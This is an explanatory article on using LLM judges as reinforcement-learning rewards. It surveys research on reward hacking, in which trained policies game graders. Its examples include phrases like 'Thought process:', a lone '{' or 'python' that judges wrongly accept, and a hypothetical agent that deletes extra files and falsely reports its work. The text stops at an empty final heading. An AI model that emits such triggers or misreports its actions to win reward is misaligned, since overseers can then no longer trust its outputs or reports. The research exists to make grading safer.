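# Using LLM-judge rewards in reinforcement learning: when a grader's verdicts are unsafe to train on and when a fixed rule should replace them

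## How does a language model's verdict become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a numerical score and adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a model has learned to predict text. They call the score the reward, and they call the model being trained the policy because it chooses outputs.

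A short program can compute the reward for an arithmetic problem or a piece of code. There is usually no such program for a medical answer, an essay or a long task carried out by an AI agent, so developers increasingly use a second language model, called an LLM judge or grader. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. How much harm those mistakes do depends on how training uses the judge's verdicts to update the policy.

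### From samples to advantages

A training step starts with a prompt. The policy writes several outputs for it, which differ because a language model draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. The grader scores each output. An optimiser then changes the policy's parameters a little, so that the tokens of high-scoring outputs become more probable and those of low-scoring outputs less so. Nobody has to write an example answer, but the policy learns only from things it already does at least occasionally, because the grader can score only the outputs it produces.

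In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 outputs for each of 32 questions per step. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training required scoring more than five million outputs. Few teams could pay people to grade that many, which is why there is interest in automatic graders.

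DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each output with the others for the same prompt. If a group of G outputs earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of output i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a reward from the mean). An output with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and the size of the advantage sets how hard the update pushes. Two further parts of the formula for the update hold the policy back. One clips the change that a single update can make, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

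PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO omits the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and takes its baseline from the group's scores instead. DeepSeek still lists GRPO in the training of its V4 models.

Only differences in reward within a group affect the update. Adding 0.3 to every reward changes nothing, and the model learns nothing from a group whose outputs all earn the same reward, whether they are good or bad. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences. If half of a group scores 0.80 and the other half 0.79, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for scores of 1 and 0. A tiny difference in a judge's scores can therefore affect an update as much as the difference between right and wrong. Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO,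 drop the division (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*), but DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps it (Raschka, *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*).

### Rules, judges with a reference, judges without one

A deterministic rule is a check that runs as code and always gives the same verdict on the same output. DeepSeek-AI's rules compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and ran programs against test cases. Researchers call training on such rules reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Rules can also be wrong (a plain string comparison rejects "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2"). DeepSeek-AI still used only rules for reasoning tasks, because it had seen learned reward models lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. For general requests, the company did use reward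 models, which are networks that learn to score from labelled examples such as preferences between pairs of answers. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on the preference reward may lead to hacking.

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. A developer writes a prompt that describes the task, includes the output and asks for a score. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists the common setups: the judge picks the better of two answers, rates one answer on a scale, or rates one answer by comparing it with a trusted reference.

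A reference answer makes a large difference. With one, the judge mostly has to decide whether two texts agree. Without one, it has to rely on its own knowledge and how the answer looks, and *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that such a judge measures plausibility rather than correctness. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with both kinds of reward and tested them on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. Training on ratings without a reference gave a score of 23.9%, compared with 31.7% for ratings with a reference. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which covers 13 language models and five datasets, also supports using references.

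Somebody has to supply the reference answers, and for a lot of open-ended work a good answer can look nothing like the reference.

### Rubrics

A rubric splits the judgement into a list of criteria, each with a weight. The idea comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, recount. The judge takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the output meets it. In the version that Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, describe, the judge produces a single token, True or False, and True earns the weight of that criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met over the total weight:

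$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the output meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues point out that RLVR is the special case of a single criterion that code can check.

In their own experiments, the researchers gave a language model a reference answer for each prompt and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. The model labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers converted these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 for the weighted sum. The pitfalls were phrased positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so an output earns points for avoiding the error.

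The strongest variant gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one overall rating instead of computing a weighted sum. It beat ratings without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Part of the HealthBench gain may come from the policy fitting that particular judge, because the same model, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the rewards in training and graded the final test. This is a less likely explanation for the smaller GPQA gain, because multiple-choice questions have an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues found the weighted sum more brittle than the overall rating, though easier to interpret and control.

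*Autorubric* (2026) used weighted criteria in a smaller run of 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria. On the 81 prompts held back from training, the mean score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses with full marks rose from 21 to 30. The same 81 prompts were also used to pick the best version of the model, which inflates the result a little.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces rubric-guided reinforcement learning back to Constitutional AI (2022), in which a fixed set of written principles guided a model's feedback, and to Rule Based Rewards (2024), in which short natural-language rules served directly as rewards for safety training. *Rubrics as Rewards* gave every prompt its own checklist and used it as the reward for expert questions in medicine and science.

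The method then spread quickly, mostly to tasks where RLVR cannot be used. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) lists clinical advice, scientific exposition, instruction following and creative writing as tasks that no available program can check, and describes rubric training as increasingly the default for them. It also lists drawbacks, including a call to an expensive judge for every output. In medicine, *RubricHub* (2026) reports that rubric training raised a 14-billion-parameter open model's HealthBench score above GPT-5's. For writing, *Writer-R1* (2026) builds a separate rubric for each request and shows it to the policy before the policy writes.

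Grading by separate criteria also suits agents, because a request to an agent usually makes several demands and a single test of the result can miss most of them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) found that agents failed by using poor search strategies or by not paging through incomplete results, and a rubric can include a specific criterion for each of these faults. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains agents to search the web and write cited reports, lets the judge award half marks on a criterion. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains similar agents and bases half of the total reward on the rubric and the rest on format, citations and tool use.

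Judges have a harder time grading agentic runs than short answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined coding runs whose records averaged about 49,000 tokens, and even the best judge scored 10.6 points below perfect.

Some developers use both rules and a judge, either on separate tasks or in combination. According to Raschka, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses rules for reasoning and agent tasks and a separate rubric for each prompt for general requests. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict what an agent's environment will return, combines a judge's rubric with a rule in a ratio of nine to one and includes the rule to guard against reward hacking.

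### An agent that deletes too much

Rubrics for agents can also cover what the agent should not do. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent for virtual worlds that learns from its own attempts. A Gemini model rates a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that includes "not performing unnecessary actions" as well as completing the task. A criterion like this is a restraint criterion. It targets over-action, which is doing more than the user asked for or authorised.

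Suppose a user asks an agent to delete one outdated file. The rubric has three criteria: the agent deleted the file (weight 5), its report is accurate (3), and nothing else changed (2). The weights add up to 10, so each score is the points earned divided by 10.

| Run | File deleted (5) | Report accurate (3) | Nothing else changed (2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: deletes the file and says so | met | met | met | 1.0 |
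| Over-acting: also deletes other files, reports everything | met | met | unmet | 0.8 |
| Idle: does nothing and says so | unmet | met | met | 0.5 |
| Over-acting with a false report | met | unmet | unmet | 0.5 |

The ranking looks sensible at the top, but further down, an honest agent that did nothing ties with one that deleted the wrong files and lied about it. Any weighted sum can produce such ties, because different patterns of verdicts can add up to the same reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) raises this as a general objection to adding up points.

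GRPO computes each run's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight runs, where four over-act and report it accurately and four are idle, the mean is (4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.65. Every run lies 0.15 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.15. An over-acting run gets an advantage of (0.8 − 0.65) / 0.15 = +1, and an idle run gets −1. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight in the standard deviation gives ±0.94.) The update makes over-action more likely, even though the judge marked it down in all four runs and every verdict was correct.

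The update cannot treat the extra deletions separately either. Standard GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole run, so the commands that deleted the wrong files become more likely along with the command that deleted the right one.

The sign flips if four clean runs replace the four idle ones. The mean rises to 0.9, and each over-acting run gets −1 for the same behaviour and the same score of 0.8. When a group contains clean, over-acting and idle runs, this rubric discourages over-action only if the ratio of clean to idle runs is higher than three to two. A policy that seldom produces a clean run early in training may not reach that ratio.

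### Measuring a model and training it

So far the judge has made no mistakes. Now suppose that, in the group of four clean and four over-acting runs, it misses the extra deletions in one run and passes that run as clean. This is a false positive, a bad output that the grader accepts.

If a team uses the scores only to measure how well the agent behaves, the judge's mistake raises the group's average from 0.90 to 0.925, a small error that the team can estimate by checking a sample of runs by hand. But if the team uses the same scores as rewards, the mistake raises the misjudged run's advantage from −1 to about +0.77. Training then makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat that run, including whatever made its deletions easy to overlook.

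Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. They also found that almost all published error rates for graders come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas in training the outputs shift as the policy learns. Because the reward drives this shift, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set may not carry over to the outputs it will have to grade.

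## Why can a judge that measures well be unsafe as a reward?

When people start optimising a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they cared about. Universities, for example, have turned down their strongest applicants to look more selective. Computer scientists call this Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Likewise, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of outputs tends to stop reflecting how well it grades once a model is trained on its verdicts. Some of a judge's mistakes barely affect training and others ruin it, and the error rate is a poor guide to which kind it makes.

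### Almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare two rewards: the proxy, which training uses, and the true reward, which a perfect grader would give. Write P(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π, and T(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π₁ and π₂ such that

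$$P(\pi_1) < P(\pi_2) \quad \text{and} \quad T(\pi_1) > T(\pi_2)$$

Moving from π₁ to π₂ then raises the reward and makes the policy worse.

Nearly every imperfect judge meets this condition. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, a proxy avoids it only if it is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Roughly, this is because a policy can mix its outputs in any proportion, and its average reward is linear in those proportions. If the two rewards differ by more than a shift and a change of scale, some change to the mixture raises one and lowers the other.

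Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability is not much help in choosing a judge, because almost any judge would count as hackable. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest that later work should weight each bad policy by the chance that training reaches it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the two definitions and describes this one as less strict. This definition also fits LLM judges well, because testing a judge on the starting policy's outputs checks the correlation, but training on a judge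 that passes easily can still make the policy worse.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose every output is either good (r* = 1) or bad (r* = 0), and the judge returns 1 or 0. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that the judge accepts a bad output. The false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that it rejects a good one. If all bad outputs share the same ρ⁺ and all good outputs share the same ρ⁻, then a bad output earns ρ⁺ on average and a good one earns 1 − ρ⁻. A single formula covers both cases, where r̃ is the reward the judge gives:

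$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each reward. If a share p of the outputs is good, the expected mean is ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p, and the subtraction leaves

$$(1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)(r^* - p) = J\,(r^* - p)$$

The constant ρ⁺ drops out. A perfect judge would give r* − p, so random errors only multiply the signal by J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, known in statistics as Youden's index. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor.

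Suppose a judge has ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, so J = 0.7, and half of the outputs in a group are good. Good outputs receive an average reward of 0.9, bad ones receive 0.2, and the group mean is 0.55. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.35 and −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 for a perfect judge. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this, because the judge's mistakes add to the spread of the rewards. The gap in average advantage between good and bad outputs is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Here the gap is about 1.4, compared with 2 for a perfect judge.

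The sign of J matters most. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO as a competition between good and bad ways of answering. When J is positive, the good ones eventually win, and noise only delays this. When J is zero, the policy drifts, and when J is negative, training makes it worse. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy. After 1,410 steps, it reached 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7 and 13.4% at J = 0, but fell to 0.16% at J = −0.1.

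Random errors do so little harm because the policy cannot learn to exploit them. If the judge accepts a wrong answer by chance, it is no more likely to accept that answer, or one like it, the next time. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, a judge with constant error rates and a positive J is not hackable, because its expected reward is the true reward shifted and rescaled.

### The limits of that tolerance

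The runs by Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data, with every noisy run still below the clean one, so they did not test whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, training with a checker that wrongly rejected 70% of good programs gave 16.0% accuracy, while training with one that wrongly accepted 70% of bad programs gave 14.6%.

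More training may not close the gap either. Noisy rewards weaken the training signal but not GRPO's optional penalty on drift. El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the two then balance at a lower accuracy than with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers*, which compares 58 studies of verifier errors, puts the losses in El Mansouri's experiments at 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from a training set-up that left out clipping.

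Models also differ in ways that J does not explain. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4.

The distribution of errors within a group also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained models to code with 10% of the test results flipped in different ways. The best validation score was 0.900 with clean training, 0.891 when results were flipped for a whole group at once, and 0.864 when they were flipped for single responses. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, but the correct groups outweigh the flipped ones as long as fewer than half are flipped. Flipping single responses scrambles the ranking within the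 group.

The title of that paper overstates its evidence on real judges. Plesner and colleagues redrew their controlled errors every time a prompt came up, and they state that they did not establish robustness to persistent biases, which are the kind an LLM judge mostly has.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the output is good, and systematic if it depends on something else about the prompt or the output, such as a keyword or a format. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

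An average error rate can hide an exploitable error. Say a judge accepts 95% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones, so J = 0.94, but the bad outputs it accepts all open with the same phrase, which it accepts every time. An output with the phrase then earns 1.0, while a good output earns 0.95 on average, so training favours the phrase over being right. If the policy comes to use the phrase in every output and never answers properly, the false-positive rate on its outputs is 100% and J is −0.05, even though the judge hasn't changed.

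Egashira and colleagues introduced errors like this on purpose. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where code can check every answer, and added one known flaw at a time to the checker. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 500 training steps.

| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
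| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen finished about three points lower than it would have without those errors. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers because they contained a particular word, Qwen lost 21 points if the word was "Certainly" and nearly its whole score if it was "python". *Correlated Proxies* counts a run as reward hacking if it leaves the model worse than it started, so only the "python" runs qualify.

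The two words had such different effects because each came with a different way of answering. When the models used "python", they began writing Python-like code that was never executed, then made up a result. They put "Certainly" in front of ordinary working that was mostly correct. The policy then stopped improving because nearly every output already earned full reward.

Egashira and colleagues measured this link with conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get under a perfect checker. They ran 51 more training runs, using three-word phrases as triggers. Training collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and associated with wrong answers, and it plateaued when the phrase was associated with right answers. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers faded out before they could do harm. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" were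 about equally associated with wrong answers, but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's outputs and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" produced a model that repeated its prompt over and over and got 2% of the sums right, while rewarding "let me verify" produced one that got 89% right.

Whether a flaw does harm therefore depends on the policy as much as on the checker. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that destroyed the base model had no effect on it. The harm also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models did not exploit it at all. A correct answer always earned the full reward, so a model that could learn the sums probably did better by solving them than by using a trigger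 that worked half the time.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. In one comparison, the researchers halved the range of near-misses the checker accepted by allowing only those on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes, but the models ended up worse, probably because the remaining mistakes all pushed them in the same direction.

Systematic false negatives did much less damage, because a policy can usually learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the task, but with a delay.

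Using a perfect checker on one step in ten mostly repaired the plateaus, but "python" still caused a collapse unless the checker graded every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Some systematic grading errors give the policy no pattern it can learn to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a real set of coding tests that accepts wrong programs on particular tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points, did not grow over 800 steps, and left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

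Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. This explains much of the apparent conflict over whether noise is harmless or destructive, since the papers on each side have mostly studied different kinds of noise. The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most of the tasks were mathematical, and none trained an agent on long tasks.

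### Which loophole will the policy find first?

Egashira and colleagues planted the flaws themselves, so they knew where to look. An ordinary LLM judge can cause the same kind of collapse, but a team using one has to work out which of its many flaws the policy will find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, November 2026) showed that a simple calculation before training can often predict this.

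A policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes produces and that the judge sometimes accepts. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates and call the product the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

A pattern's exposure is its propensity, the share of the starting policy's outputs that show it, multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern alone. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. With 256 responses a step, a pattern found in 1% of outputs and accepted by the judge 63% of the time is rewarded 256 × 0.01 × 0.63 ≈ 1.6 times per step.

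The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one. Judges of this kind sometimes accept answers with no content, even though the comparison should be easy. Lyu and colleagues took 14 patterns of such answers from earlier work, including a lone "{", random characters, the word "True", the opener "Thought process:", fake system notices and bare claims that the answer is correct. They measured false-positive rates by testing one fixed string for each pattern on seven judges and 471 problems.

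Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the original policy fell into any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers trained the policy to produce these strings more often. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the strings so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern appeared at a different one of these rates in each version. This changed how often the policy produced a pattern but not how the judge treated it, so the researchers could test whether propensity has an effect of its own.

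The researchers did 36 main runs of 300 steps each. In 24 of them, they trained the three versions with each of four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. In another nine, they trained the three versions with each of three judges held back for testing, on hard problems only. The last three were control runs with no planted patterns. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, tracked which answers were actually correct. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test outputs that were wrong answers of that kind, accepted by the judge, rose by at least five percentage points and stayed up at the next test.

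In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it had the highest value on neither factor.

The false-positive rate has predictive value by itself. On the standard scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.937 at separating exploited patterns from the rest, and exposure scored 0.974. Exposure is better at predicting which of several bad flaws the policy will exploit first. It also roughly predicted when, since doubling a pattern's exposure about halved the time until the policy exploited it. In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with exposure below 1.92 expected rewards per step.

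Planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so the policy was arguably very artificial. Lyu and colleagues ran six further trainings with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of its two factors predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions beforehand. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six trainings.

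They also repeated the run four times, each time using a rule to block one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit next in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the two runs that blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited another only 10 to 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a second exploit spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once an exploit makes up most of a group, the group's mean reward rises to that exploit's acceptance rate, so only responses that the judge accepts even more often can earn a positive advantage.

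### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

All 12 cases came from the hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. No pattern spread on the easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times out of eight, even when a pattern was expected to earn as many as 9.4 rewards per step at the start. The judges were no stricter on the easy problems, since they accepted the planted patterns equally often on both sets.

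GRPO may explain this, because it scores each response relative to the others in its group. If a judge accepts one response in a group of eight, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so that response gets an advantage of about +2.6. If it accepts five of the eight, each gets only about +0.8. On a hard problem, an empty "{" may be the only response that gets any reward, and the update then pushes strongly towards it. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

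An exploit also has to beat the group's average reward to gain an advantage. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. A string accepted 63% of the time therefore does far better than a typical response to a hard problem, but no better than a typical response to an easy one. This means the exploit gains more on hard prompts, where the policy has most to learn. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, but the difference in advantage remained when the researchers compared problems from a single source.

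### The more accurate judge was the less safe one

Two of the seven judges were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small general reasoning model, and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model after extra training as a verifier. Lyu and colleagues tested both on 1,000 of the policy's own answers, half of them right and half wrong. The verifier scored 0.979 and its base model 0.933, so the verifier would be the obvious choice on this evidence.

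The ranking reversed when the two judges were used as rewards. On hard problems, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the verifier's base model in one. Both judges trained the same three starting policies, so the difference must come from the judges. The verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the base model. If 1% of the policy's responses were "{", they would earn 1.6 rewards per step from the verifier and 0.3 from the base model.

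The accuracy test missed this because it contained ordinary answers. A random sample of 1,000 responses from the untrained policy would have only about a 10% chance of including any of the 14 patterns. The extra training had made the verifier better at judging common answers but worse at judging some very rare ones, and reinforcement learning is very good at making rare answers common.

J does not help here either. Accuracy in this test is the average of the acceptance rate on right answers and the rejection rate on wrong ones, which equals (1 + J)/2. The scores therefore correspond to J = 0.96 for the verifier and 0.87 for its base model. Both values would be excellent if the errors were random.

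Accuracy still matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. The safest judge in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, xVerify, was 98.5% accurate and accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 98.7% accurate, and the policy exploited it in both of the two-pattern runs that used it. Above some level, accuracy on ordinary outputs no longer seems to distinguish safe judges from unsafe ones.

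These results come from one small policy trained for 300 steps on short mathematics answers. The judges were given the correct answer, so the study did not test rubrics, essays or agents. The 14 patterns were known in advance, and nobody can calculate the exposure of a flaw they have not thought of. A larger policy may well find other flaws.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that the patterns were planted. Without planting, none would have earned more than 0.03 rewards per step at the start, and the control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. That is reassuring for short runs but weak evidence about a run thirty times as long. If the relation between exposure and timing held at such low exposure, a pattern this rare would start to spread quickly after roughly 10,000 steps, about the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and rare patterns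 may die out first.

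## What happened when models were trained against a judge?

Policies also find loopholes that nobody has planted. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered one when their training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions collected from the web, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge read the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, 94.26% of the trained policy's responses were just "Thought Process:". Most of the rest were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

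Anyone could see without an answer key that this model had stopped answering. The run included the usual safeguard, a penalty on drift from the starting model with a weight of 0.01, but the model drifted anyway.

### Judges that accept an empty answer

To see whether this judge was unusual, Zhao and colleagues tested ten existing judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses that contained no answer. These included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. GPT-4o (14.6%), Claude 4 Sonnet (12.4%) and o1 (6.0%) accepted them less often, but GPT-4o still accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer to 53.6% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current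 ones.

The judges were given the reference answer, and the prompt for the general-purpose models told them to reply no if a solution was unclear or incomplete. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because on 500 normal responses Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

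Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the policy's response. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero, which fits this explanation. On NaturalReasoning, which has more open questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must also be another cause. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the overall false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

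Retraining the judge worked much better. The researchers started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, which typically restated the problem and introduced a plan, and labelled these sentences as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples. It accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of the ten were in its training data. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90.

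Fine-tuning on the original 160,000 examples alone cut the same model's average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, so the fragments account for only part of the improvement. They made more difference to the worst case, which they cut from 11.5% to 2.9%.

Zhao and colleagues tested the hardened judge only on fixed responses. They did not repeat the collapsed training run with it, so they could not say whether a policy trained against it would have learned to exploit it in some other way.

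### Ten runs, five collapses

Gupta and Joshi describe a later experiment, led by Li, that trained policies against a hardened judge. The experiment first used an ordinary judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on answers to problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems. Five of ten runs with different random seeds collapsed, and in most of those five the policy settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

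Whether a run collapsed depended only on its random seed, which fixes the chance draws in a run, including which outputs the policy samples. A team that trained once with this judge would have had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a team that trained three times would still have had a one-in-eight chance. Most of the evidence in this field comes from one or a few runs per setting, so a report that a judge "was not hacked" should count as weak evidence unless it covers several seeds.

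Li's team then fine-tuned the judge on the tokens that had fooled it. Over ten seeds, the mean number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The original mean was higher than the median because a minority of the runs produced most of the false positives. The fine-tuned judge prevented all eight false-positive collapses that the team had seen across two datasets.

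A new search still found tokens that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. At those rates, a policy might never learn to exploit them, but that depends on how often it produces them. The experiment also covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

It is also hard to say how often openers and empty strings would take over in other settings. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, and the more accurate but less safe one, R1-Distill-Verifier, had already failed without any planting in earlier work by Huang and colleagues. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reward in that earlier run diverged from true accuracy near step 450. When Lyu and colleagues trained their own unplanted policy against the same verifier, the policy produced only 5 such strings in 76,800 responses and exploited none of them. But their run stopped at step 300, and the two set-ups differ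 in other ways.

### Judge scores that rise while accuracy falls

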